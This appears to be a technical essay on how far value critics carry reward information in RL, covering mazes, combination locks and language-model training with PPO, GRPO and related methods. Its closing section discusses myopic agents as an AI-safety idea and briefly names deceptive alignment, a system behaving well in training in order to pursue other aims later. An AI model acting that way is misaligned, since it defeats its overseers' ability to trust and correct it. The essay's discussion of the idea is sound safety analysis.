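On the five-state chain, the TD error at S1 was zero while the value estimate there was completely wrong. A critic with larger value errors can even have smaller TD errors. If a critic overestimates every state by 10 at γ = 0.99, each TD error is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 in size. If its errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 from one step to the next, each TD error is 1.99 in size, about 20 times larger, even though the value errors are ten times smaller. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that one critic can have a smaller expected TD error than another at every state-action pair without having a smaller value error at any of them.

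When γ is 1, the relation between the two is exact. Take a deterministic path of H steps under a fixed policy. Let Qₜ be the critic's estimate at step t, let Q*ₜ be the true value under that policy, and let εₜ = Qₜ − Q*ₜ be the value error. Here it is convenient to write the TD error as the estimate minus its target:

eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy 0 = Q*ₜ − rₜ − Q*ₜ₊₁. Subtracting this from the line above removes the reward and leaves eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁. Adding up these differences from step t to the end cancels everything in between, and the error at the end is zero, so

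εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_(H−1)

The value error at the start is the sum of all the TD errors on the way to the goal. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and points out that it holds for any critic at any time during training.

The identity gives an estimate if we assume that the TD errors average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The typical value error at the start is then √(H × L), where L is the TD loss (the mean squared TD error). With L = 0.01 and H = 4,096, this is about 6.4, although a typical TD error is only 0.1.

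The same loss can occur with a much larger value error, or with almost none. If all 4,096 TD errors were +0.1, the value error at the start would be about 410. If they alternated between +0.1 and -0.1, it would be close to zero. Xu and colleagues mention one possible source of errors with the same sign, a network that shrinks its values towards zero in a task where all the rewards are negative.

A discount factor below 1 gives less weight to later TD errors, as it does to later rewards, so the estimate of accumulated error can't exceed √(L/(1−γ²)). For a loss L of 0.01, this bound is 0.7 at γ = 0.99 and 2.2 at γ = 0.999.

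### How a target network can hide slow propagation

The identity also holds for slow propagation. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, every state beyond K has the value −K, so its TD error is −K + 1 + K = 1. These errors sum to the start state's value error, H − K.

With a slowly moving target network, errors of that size may not show up in the training loss, because the loss compares the critic with the target network instead of with itself. Beyond K, the critic can match its target, −1 plus the target network's value, almost perfectly, so the loss is near zero. The target network then moves down by only τ per update and the critic follows it, so the values can stay far from correct for a very long time. Using the critic's own estimate on both sides gives a TD error of 1 again.

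The two causes therefore leave different traces in a task with −1 per step:

| Measurement | Slow propagation | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start state | About −K, which is too high | Near −H, wrong in either direction |
| Value error by distance from the goal | Zero up to K, then 1 more per step | Grows gradually |
| TD error with the critic on both sides | About 1 in every state beyond K | Usually small, with mixed signs |
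| Effect of a change in the goal's reward | None beyond K | Nearly full, even at the start |
| Effect of longer training | K increases | May be none |

Switching to n-step returns doesn't help distinguish slow propagation from accumulated error, because it speeds up propagation and also gives errors fewer chances to enter. With discounting, *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives an accumulated error that scales with 1/(1−γʰ) for targets that span h steps, instead of 1/(1−γ) for one-step targets. At γ = 0.999 and h = 64, that factor is about 16 instead of 1,000.

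### The combination lock

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues argue that accumulated error is the main reason one-step Q-learning fails on long tasks. Their simplest test is a combination lock, a row of H states with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, and the incorrect one sends the agent back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the discount factor γ is 1.

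The network receives each state as a string of binary digits, 12 when H is 4,096, and the order of the states is random, so neighbouring states have unrelated inputs. The network therefore can't generalise along the row, which makes the lock a fairly good test of calculations that treat the network as a table.

Park and colleagues trained a one-step DQN and a 64-step DQN on fixed datasets, with H from 256 to 4,096. Each method's dataset covered the states and actions evenly, and the correct values were the same for both methods. The one-step agent's success rate fell faster as H grew. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the goal.

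Larger networks, lower learning rates and lower target-network rates gave the one-step agent little or no improvement. The 64-step agent did far better, even with the default network. Park and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate over the horizon, though they concede that one-step learning might succeed with a very low learning rate and a much larger network.

An agent can still choose correctly when its value error is large. In the first state, the right action leads to the second state and the wrong one leads back to the first, which adds one step. Both action values include the same accumulated error from the second state onwards, so that error cancels when the agent compares them. The agent chooses wrongly only if the TD error of the wrong action exceeds 1. With typical TD errors of 0.1, the first state's value could be off by 6.4 and the agent would still open the lock.

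But an agent that always picks the higher value must choose correctly in all H states. A single wrong choice sends it back to the start, and it then repeats the same mistake forever, so a few TD errors above 1 are enough to make it fail. Park and colleagues report the lock results as curves without printed values. The axis for squared TD error is marked at 0 and 2.5, and the axis for value error at 0 and 100. These scales are compatible with the square-root rule, which gives a value error of 64 for a TD loss of 1 at H = 4,096.

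### Could the information have reached the start?

Slow propagation would also produce value errors that grow with distance from the goal, so the training settings matter. Park and colleagues trained for 5 million updates with a target rate τ of 0.005. As explained for deep Q-learning, a target network limits how far reward information can travel to about τ times the number of updates, or 25,000 steps here. Crossing 4,096 states takes at least 819,000 updates, or 16% of the run.

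Replay adds a delay because, at H = 4,096, batches of 512 include each of the 8,192 state-action pairs about once every 16 updates. For reward information to cross the whole lock in time, the network has to close only about 1.6% of the gap to its target each time it trains on a pair.

The size of the errors also makes it very likely that the reward information reached the start, or nearly so, and that accumulation explains most of the remaining error. If the information had stopped 1,000 steps short of the start, the start's value would be wrong by 1,000. The plot of value error by position has axis marks at 0 and 200, which suggests errors of a few hundred at most.

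This doesn't fully carry over to the success rates, which average all evaluations during the run, including early ones. The 64-step agent needs only 64 bootstraps to cover 4,096 states, and the target network allows that many after about 13,000 updates. The one-step agent can't learn the right first action until about 16% of the run has passed, so slow propagation alone could lower its average success at the longest horizon by around 16 percentage points.

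The experiments with lower target rates are even less informative, because a lower rate also slows propagation:

| Target rate | Limit on reach after 5 million updates | Updates needed to cross 4,096 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (default) | 25,000 | 0.8 million |
| 0.002 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| 0.0005 | 2,500 | 8.2 million |
| 0.0002 | 1,000 | 20.5 million |

At the two lowest target rates, a table could not have solved the longest lock even with perfect updates, so these rates would have failed to help under either explanation. Lower learning rates have a similar drawback. Raising the target rate or training on the lock for longer would have been a better test.

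### A thousandfold error on the same lock

Xu and colleagues compared a new method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), with one-step and 64-step TD learning on the same kind of lock. They recorded stretches of up to 64 transitions and replaced between 0 and 2.2% of the later actions in them with wrong ones. After 1 million updates, they measured the value error over all state-action pairs for H from 512 to 4,096.

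With clean data, 64-step TD and HQL stayed accurate, while the error of one-step TD grew by three orders of magnitude between H = 512 and H = 4,096. With wrong actions in the data, 64-step TD failed badly because its targets include the steps lost to those actions. One wrong action close to the goal sets the agent back nearly H steps. One-step TD was unaffected by the wrong actions, and HQL had the lowest error at every horizon.

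The square-root rule doesn't predict anything like the thousandfold increase that Xu and colleagues present as support for their analysis. Making the lock eight times as long should multiply the error by √8, or about 2.8, if the TD loss stays the same. Even if all the TD errors had the same sign, the factor would be only eight. So either the TD loss also rose enormously or something else went wrong.

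Slow propagation is a plausible cause. The paper's appendix lists a target rate of 0.005 as a setting its experiments share, but gives none specific to the lock. If the shared rate applies, the limit after 1 million updates is 5,000 steps, only slightly more than the 4,096 required. If the batches also contain 512 pairs, the network has to close about 35% of the gap each time it trains on a pair for the information to arrive in time, compared with only about 3% for H = 2,048.

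The error could therefore jump between those two lengths. If the reward information stopped 1,000 steps short of the start at H = 4,096, the start's value would be off by about 1,000. The value of the wrong action in every state would be off by about the same amount, because every wrong action leads back to the start. The typical error over all state-action pairs would then be about 700, even with no accumulated error.

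The sign of the errors would help distinguish slow propagation from accumulated error, since slow propagation always leaves the start state's value too high. Both papers plot only the size of the error, so for the lock with 4,096 states, Park's results after 5 million updates are better evidence of accumulated error than Xu's after 1 million.

### A billion transitions of robot data

Park and colleagues also tested agents on four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two button puzzles, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They trained the agents only on recorded data, using datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions. To rule out other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

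They tested four standard methods, including SAC+BC, which trains a one-step critic and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. None solved every task, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle. Adding 25- or 50-step returns to SAC+BC, without changing the network, greatly improved its results on many of the tasks.

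The researchers then tried nine other ways to improve one-step learning: networks up to 35 times as large, transformers, more flexible policies, more critics, weight decay, lower learning rates, lower target rates, larger batches and training runs five times as long. Some of these changes helped on particular tasks, but none was as generally effective as shortening the horizon.

Not all of these failures come from the critic. After 1 million updates on 100 million transitions of cube data, SAC+BC with 50-step returns still had a success rate of zero. A method that learns no values reached 19%. It imitates the data by first predicting an intermediate goal and then predicting the actions that lead there. On this task, splitting the policy into these two steps mattered more than fixing the values.

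Slow propagation is harder to rule out in the maze than on the lock. The target rate and the number of updates are the same, so the target network again allows reward information to travel back 25,000 steps, and episodes last at most 4,000. But 5 million batches of 1,024 transitions cover the billion-transition dataset only about five times. With that many passes, a tabular value function would carry information back only about five steps, or about 250 with 50-step returns. As with Transitive RL, the rest of the propagation has to come from generalisation.

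For the same number of updates, a larger dataset also gets fewer passes. A dataset of 1 million transitions gets about 5,000. One-step learning could therefore stop improving with more data partly because each transition is used in fewer updates. Longer training and larger batches both increase the number of passes, and both helped in the humanoid maze, as expected if propagation is slow. Neither significantly improved results on the other three tasks, although even 25 million updates make only about 26 passes.

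### Values that rise above zero

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the same maze. The experiment used 100 million transitions, a discount factor of 0.995 and rewards of −1 or 0, so every correct value lies between −200 and 0.

In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD, the average predicted value rose past zero to more than 900. Slow propagation can't cause this, because it leaves values between their near-zero start and their correct negative level. Bootstrapping was compounding the critics' overestimates.

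Long-horizon Q-Learning (LQL) adds two penalties to the one-step loss. Both use the fact that acting optimally now can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. If the recorded rewards plus a later value exceed an earlier estimate, one penalty pushes the earlier estimate up. If a later estimate is so high that following the recorded path to it would beat the best action at an earlier state, the other penalty pushes the later estimate down. Each penalty is zero otherwise.

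| Method in the giant humanoid maze | Average success over five tasks, % |
|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 |
| 4-step TD | 38.4 |
| 8-step TD | 26.4 |
| 16-step TD | 13.6 |
| 64-step TD | 6.1 |
| LQL with 64-step segments | 75.7 |

LQL kept the predicted values within the possible range, and this success is evidence against slow propagation. If slow propagation were the only problem, all distant states would have a value of about −K. Following the recorded path for m steps would give a total reward of −m and lead to a state whose estimated value was no higher than the first state's. Neither inequality would be violated, so both penalties would be zero and LQL would learn no faster than one-step TD.

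Fast propagation alone isn't enough for n-step TD to succeed. Information travels 16 times as fast with n = 64 as with n = 4, but the success rate is much lower with n = 64. The robot in the recorded data wandered through the maze without trying to reach the test goals, so 64-step returns reflect many poor actions.

Xu and colleagues add this cost to the square-root rule. If the recorded actions are worse than the policy's own by an average of A per step, the squared value error at the start is roughly

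(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

For H = 4,096, n = 64 and L = 0.01, the error from accumulated TD errors is 0.8, compared with 6.4 for one-step learning. But if A is 0.01, the error from poor actions is 40.

### Extending only some targets

HQL is designed to avoid this problem. At each recorded action, it samples N alternatives from a policy that imitates the data. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as every alternative, the target continues through it for another step. Otherwise, the target bootstraps there.

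On six sets of five robot tasks, HQL had an average success rate of 74%. LQL reached 62%, and the best ordinary TD method, with 8-step returns, reached 49%. On the three-cube tasks, HQL succeeded 54% of the time, while both ungated multi-step methods scored zero.

Of HQL's targets, 77% were ordinary one-step targets, 17% covered two steps, and 6% covered three or more. None covered more than six of the 16 available steps. These proportions are close to what chance would give. If a recorded action is no better or worse than four sampled ones, it ranks first one time in five, so 80% of targets would stop after one step.

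The average target therefore covered between 1.3 and 1.5 steps, so HQL carried information back at most about one and a half times as fast as one-step TD. That is a small gain in speed for such a large gain in performance, which suggests that the quality of the targets mattered more than speed on these tasks. Speed could still have mattered more than the average suggests if the few long targets fell where information was held up, such as at the rarely used door between two rooms.

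Xu and colleagues also tested a version of HQL that treats 25 actions as one decision, on eight tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. With one run per task, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step returns and 46% for 200-step returns. The comparison shows how harmful long returns can be, but it didn't include a one-step critic, so it doesn't show how far one-step learning would have reached.

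The training settings for the one-step runs show where slow propagation remains possible:

| One-step run | Updates | Limit from the target network | Longest distance or episode | Times each transition or pair is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, lock | 5 million | 25,000 | 4,096 | 312,500 |
| Xu and colleagues, lock, if the shared settings apply | 1 million | 5,000 | 4,096 | 62,500 |
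| Park and colleagues, humanoid maze, largest dataset | 5 million | 25,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Abraham and colleagues, humanoid maze, before new experience | 1 million | 5,000 | 4,000 | 82 |
| Xu and colleagues, humanoid maze, before new experience | 1 million | 5,000 | 4,000 | 128 |

In all three maze runs, the target network leaves enough time for reward information to cross the maze, but each transition is sampled far fewer times than there are steps in an episode. A one-step critic can therefore carry that information across the maze only if its network generalises well, and the same generalisation can let its errors grow. None of the three papers reports changing the reward at the goal and retraining, which would show how much of the failure remains once the information has arrived.

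## Estimating the reach of critics over long token sequences in language models

A language model solving a maths problem may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and receive a single reward when a program checks its final answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on automatically checked rewards as the newest type of post-training, the stage that follows basic training on text. A critic used in this training has to predict, from as early as the first word, whether the answer will be right.

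### One token per step

Text generation can be modeled as a loop of states, actions and rewards, like a maze or a game. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the prefix to form the new state. Every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward for the whole answer.

Designers usually set γ to 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the true value of a prefix is then the probability that the model will finish correctly from there. Without a discount horizon, only training limits how far ahead the critic can predict reward.

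The standard algorithm with a critic is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes a batch of answers, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also limits how much one batch can change the model. The advantage of a token is the amount by which it beats the model's average choice at that point. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes it from the critic's TD errors δ, here with γ = 1:

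Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain the two extremes of λ. At λ = 0 only the first TD error remains, which has little noise but contains any error in the critic. At λ = 1 the sum of TD errors reduces to the observed reward minus the critic's prediction, which has no bias but more noise. The critic's training target is its old prediction plus the advantage, so λ also affects how the critic learns.

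### λ as a decay and as a speed

Let V(d) be the critic's old prediction at distance d from the end of an answer, and let R be the final reward. Writing out the sum gives the target at distance d:

(1 − λ)[V(d−1) + λV(d−2) + … + λ^(d−2)V(1)] + λ^(d−1)R

The reward has weight λᵗ in the target for the token t positions before the last one. With the common setting λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.006 at t = 100.

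Like the tiny first updates in *RUDDER*, that figure covers only the first round, so it understates how much the critic can learn about distant rewards. In later rounds, the rest of the target consists of the critic's predictions at later tokens, which already contain reward information from earlier rounds.

To find the speed, suppose the critic matches its targets exactly after each round. The weights in the target add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities for a walk that moves forward through the answer and stops after each token with probability 1 − λ. A walk that stops early contributes the critic's old prediction at that point, and a walk that reaches the end contributes the reward. If the answer had no end, a walk would cover 1/(1 − λ) tokens on average. The old prediction came from a similar walk one round earlier. After k refits, the share of the reward that reaches a token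 d tokens before the end is the probability that k walks together cover at least d tokens, so the reach is about k/(1 − λ) tokens.

| λ | Weight of the reward 100 tokens before the last | Average tokens per refit | Refits to cover 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8,192 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 20 | about 410 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 | about 83 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 | about 9 |
| 1 | 1 | the whole answer | 1 |

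At λ = 0.95 in a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the reward's direct weight at the first token is about 10⁻¹⁸², but that token's learned value still reaches half its correct value after 410 refits. It rises from 10% of the correct value at about refit 385 to 90% at about refit 435.

PPO computes its targets once per round, so extra passes over the batch don't add refits, just as they don't with a frozen target network. If a refit closes only a fraction β of the gap to its targets, the average advance per round falls to β/(1 − λ) tokens. Most of the training runs discussed below last 150 to 1,000 rounds. With perfect refits, reward information would travel back 150 to 1,000 tokens at λ = 0, and 3,000 to 20,000 tokens at λ = 0.95.

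### Why the critic has to generalise

This calculation assumes that the critic is trained on the same prefixes in every round. An agent in a maze returns to the same squares, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ within a few tokens, and every later prefix then differs too. Most prefixes therefore occur only once in the whole training run.

A critic that stored a separate value for each prefix would therefore refit most of them only once. However long training continued, its reach would be one token at λ = 0 and 14 tokens at λ = 0.95, because 0.95¹³ is just above one half and 0.95¹⁴ is just below. A critic can reach further only if its network treats a new prefix like similar ones from earlier rounds, so the estimate of 410 refits assumes a critic that generalises perfectly between corresponding points in different answers.

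At λ = 1, the reward reaches every prefix in the first round, but the critic still has to generalise. Its training data contain one outcome for each prefix, either 0 or 1, so it has to estimate a probability from the outcomes of similar prefixes.

### Pretraining the critic and giving it its own λ

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning to two problems in the critic. Soon after training started, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores dropped.

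One cause was the critic's starting values. Designers often initialise the critic from a reward model, a network that scores complete answers. This network tends to give low scores to unfinished answers, so the critic's predictions rise as an answer gets longer. PPO counts each rise towards the advantage, which makes the advantage of early tokens too high, so the model learns to write shorter answers. The other cause was the decay of the reward at λ = 0.95.

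Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before the policy starts learning, the critic trains on answers from the fixed starting model with λ = 1. After that, the critic keeps λ = 1 while the policy uses a lower value, such as 0.95, to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that using two values of λ adds no bias to the policy's updates. But their derivation removes only the prediction that PPO subtracts from each return. With λ below 1, the returns themselves also contain predictions, so the critic's errors can still bias the updates.

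They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They report that its score rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from runs with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the second from a run with about 16,000. With the shorter limit for both, the score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%.

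| Method, limit of about 8,000 tokens | AIME score, % |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of λ | 29.4 |

The last two rows also match on a second AIME measure, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts. This suggests that the final row used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, that row shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not whether the critic benefits from λ = 1.

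Scores also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. Models whose critics had pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%, respectively, after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting. Pretraining uses λ = 1, so the critic learns from the final reward at every token before the policy's first update.

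### A λ that depends on the length of the answer

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, provides a better test because it combines both changes with five others and then removes them one at a time.

| Method | AIME 2024 score, % |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
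| VAPO | 60 |

Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to 33% to the reward decaying as it propagates backward, which can happen only if the critic's λ was below 1 in that run. The run made at most about 5,000 gradient updates. If each mini-batch contained 512 answers, those updates span about 310 rounds, enough to carry reward information back about 6,200 tokens at λ = 0.95. Slow propagation could therefore have affected much of the training. Removing pretraining did even more damage, and the model collapsed almost as badly as under plain PPO.

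VAPO's length-dependent λ applies only to the policy. For an answer of l tokens,

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l)

so 1/(1 − λ) is always 5% of the answer. This gives λ = 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and about 0.9976 for 8,192. A critic trained with this λ would need about 20 refits to cover an answer of any length, but VAPO's critic uses λ = 1 and needs only one.

Even with the longer range, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the first token's advantage, because its weight there is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, regardless of the answer's length. That advantage depends mostly on how the critic's predictions change over roughly the next 5% of the answer, with smaller contributions from later changes. If those predictions don't reflect progress over that stretch, the policy will get a misleading training signal, even if the critic was trained with the final reward as its target at every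 token.

Outside language models, the required λ also depends on the task. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which the agent can't observe part of the state. The learned policy's excess cost fell from about a third to 1% as λ rose from 0.98 to 0.99. The λ needed for this drop depended on how long the hidden part of the state continued to matter.

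### A critic with no delay can still be wrong

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the predictions of a critic trained with γ = λ = 1 on answers of up to 8,192 tokens, comparing right and wrong answers to the same problems. On ten randomly chosen problems, the curves overlapped until the last few tokens, a pattern they call the "tail effect". Because the advantage at λ = 1 is the reward minus the prediction, the tokens of a right answer all get similar credit until near the end, where it vanishes.

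The curves can overlap even when the critic is correct, because the model may have the same chance of success halfway through an answer that turns out right as halfway through one that turns out wrong. Checking this would require having the model finish the answer many times from the same prefix.

Wang and colleagues respond by dropping token-level values. Their method, SPPO, trains the critic to predict a single value for each prompt, the probability that the model will solve it. Every token in the answer then gets the same advantage, the reward minus that probability. This treats the whole answer as a single action, so reward information doesn't have to pass backward from token to token.

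| Average score over five mathematics benchmarks, % | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, eight answers per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

SPPO beat PPO by 4.0 points with the smaller model and 1.7 with the larger one. Replacing the larger model's critic with a 1.5-billion-parameter network raised that model's average slightly further, to 58.6%.

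Even this simpler prediction was rough. On 200 prompts, the critic's estimates correlated at 0.64 with the model's success rate over 64 attempts. The model solved most prompts either almost always or almost never, but the critic's estimates clustered around 0.6 to 0.7. For prompts the model almost never solved, the critic's estimate was about 0.5.

SPPO's results show that a critic can have long reach without assigning useful credit. A critic that predicted the prompt's success rate at every token would respond fully to a change in the final reward, so it would have unlimited reach by the reward-changing test. But it would not help locate the sentence where an answer went wrong.

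### Predictions that move in the wrong direction

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value at a point in an answer by having the model continue from there many times and taking the share of continuations that are correct. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO at γ = λ = 1 and saved it at five points between steps 100 and 500. Each saved model wrote eight answers to each of 64 training prompts. The model then continued each answer from nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, up to 128 times per point.

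They then checked whether the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates between neighbouring points. The two agreed 50.3% of the time at the first saved model and 45.9% at the last, while guessing would give about 50%. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer that an equation had only one solution, its estimated chance of success dropped by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

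Slow propagation can't explain this, because at λ = 1 every token's target is the final reward. Noise in the estimates could hide some of the critic's skill, since many real changes are small. Another possible explanation is that the critic is learning the values of a policy that keeps changing during training. Wang and colleagues tested both explanations by freezing the policy and training new critics on it.

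| Critic, fixed policy | Correct direction, all nonzero changes, % | Correct direction, changes larger than their estimated standard error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared-error loss | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| TPPO | 52.7 | 53.9 |

The standard critics stayed close to chance at identifying whether a stretch of reasoning had helped, even for the clearer changes. This was despite a fixed policy, which kept the target from moving, and no propagation delay.

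### Adding up the evidence from each token

The method in *TPPO* changes how the critic builds its predictions. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio: how likely the token is in answers that succeed, divided by how likely it is in answers that fail. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as common in successful answers, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

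log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

A standard critic predicts each prefix's value separately. TPPO's critic instead outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. It trains only on the final outcome. Each number affects every later prediction, so the errors in all of them help correct it. However, the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

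| Average score over seven mathematics benchmarks, % | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 1 | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. VAPO had beaten plain PPO by 55 points in its own experiments, but here it gained almost nothing on the larger model and did worse than PPO on the smaller one. The models and training data were different, and the PPO baseline here already used λ = 1, so VAPO had no propagation delay to remove.

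Better detection of progress probably explains only part of TPPO's gain. At the last saved model, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly at most about 53% of the time. The sign of its advantages improved much more, agreeing with the sampled estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's over the last four saved models. The formula may explain some of this, because the reward minus the prediction has the right sign for any prediction between 0 and 1, and TPPO's critic, unlike a standard critic, can't leave that range.

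An ablation supports both explanations. Restricting a standard critic's output to probabilities and training it with the cross-entropy loss improved PPO, but not as much as TPPO. The experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters. The method requires γ = 1 and a final reward of 0 or 1.

### GRPO has nothing to propagate

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that advantage.

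Suppose GRPO samples eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The first token gets this credit in the same round as the last, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 100,000. GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so counts of sweeps, copies or refits don't apply to it.

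With GRPO, the model has to write several answers per prompt, and a wrong step in a successful answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This limits which rewards training can find, but not how far back it can carry them. *SPPO* argues that GRPO works because, like SPPO, it treats the whole answer as one action. RLOO also compares several answers to the same prompt without a critic.

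### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that searches the web or operates a program alternates between writing and receiving results. Each piece of writing, such as a search query, is a turn. A task can take many turns and a very large number of tokens, often with a reward only at the end. Several methods in use in 2026 still bootstrap in this setting, but they measure distance in turns instead of tokens.

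The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes AgentPRM, a method that trains its critic with the one-step TD rule. Each step is one agent action, so carrying reward back through a task of 30 actions would take 30 refits. If each action took 500 tokens, a one-step critic working token by token would need 15,000 refits.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to measure reach in turns rather than tokens. It examines a critic's predictions over 2,048 attempts by a search agent, with about eight turns each. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in predicted value. The paper's method applies GAE to whole turns, so the policy's credit decays once per turn. At λ = 0.95, the final reward would reach the first of eight turns with a weight of 0.70.

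Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with a turn-level output, which uses γ = λ = 0.95, and a token-level output, which uses 1 for both. Each update carries reward information back 20 turns on average at the turn level, and the discount horizon is also 20 turns, so the discount becomes the tighter limit on the critic's reach within the first few of the run's 150 updates. With λ = 0.95 instead of 1, the token-level output could have carried reward information back only about 3,000 tokens over the whole run.

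| Success rate, % | Sokoban, reward only at the end | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 38.1 |
| PPO, values for each token | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| PPO, values for each turn | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| VETTA, both | 84.9 | 52.2 |

Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, shown to the agent here as images, and ScienceWorld is a set of text-based science tasks. Most of the improvement over token-level PPO comes from counting in turns. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences, such as that between the last two rows on ScienceWorld, could be due to chance.

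On a simulated shopping website, an agent trained with only token-level values succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% with only turn-level values and 72.8% with both. The token-level critic used λ = 1, so slow propagation again can't explain its poor result. Lack of network capacity is probably not the reason either, because in separate tests of VETTA on this website and on a set of household tasks, a critic that kept only 2 of the model's 28 layers did better than the full-sized one.

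Bootstrapping also matters when a time limit ends a task before the agent finishes. GAE normally uses the critic's prediction at that point in place of the rewards that might have followed. In experiments with agents that operate phones, *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that replacing this prediction with zero led to faster learning and higher final success. Using zero removes a source of error, but it also imposes a hard horizon, because the agent gets no credit for progress that would have led to reward after the cutoff.

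## Judging whether limited training compute keeps a value function short-sighted

Some AI safety researchers want systems that ignore distant rewards. A small training budget is a poor safeguard for this. If training ends before information about distant rewards has spread back to earlier states, the system can make the same choices as one that discounts heavily, but ordinary improvements to training remove this limit without changing the objective.

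### Why some researchers want myopic systems

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, calls an agent time-limited myopic if its discount factor is zero. Such an agent never gives up reward now to get more later. The hope is that it would have no reason for deceptive alignment, that is, behaving well during training so that it can pursue different aims afterwards.

The post illustrates the idea with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent with γ = 0 should always press it. Researchers want it to press because refraining, like deception, means accepting less now to get more later.

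The button example also shows how limited training can make an agent look myopic. Suppose we treat the next episode as the next step, set γ to 0.99 and start all values at zero. After one sweep, pressing has a value of 1 and refraining has a value of 0, so the agent presses. After two sweeps, the values are −7.91 and 0.99, and the agent refrains from then on. With γ = 0, pressing is worth 1 more than refraining after any number of sweeps, so that agent keeps pressing, and the two agents act alike only between the first and second sweeps.

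### No weight, or no information yet

"Farsighted" can therefore describe either how much weight an agent gives to later rewards or how far ahead it can work out what will happen. An agent that gives full weight to distant rewards can still ignore one because it hasn't computed that its actions lead to it.

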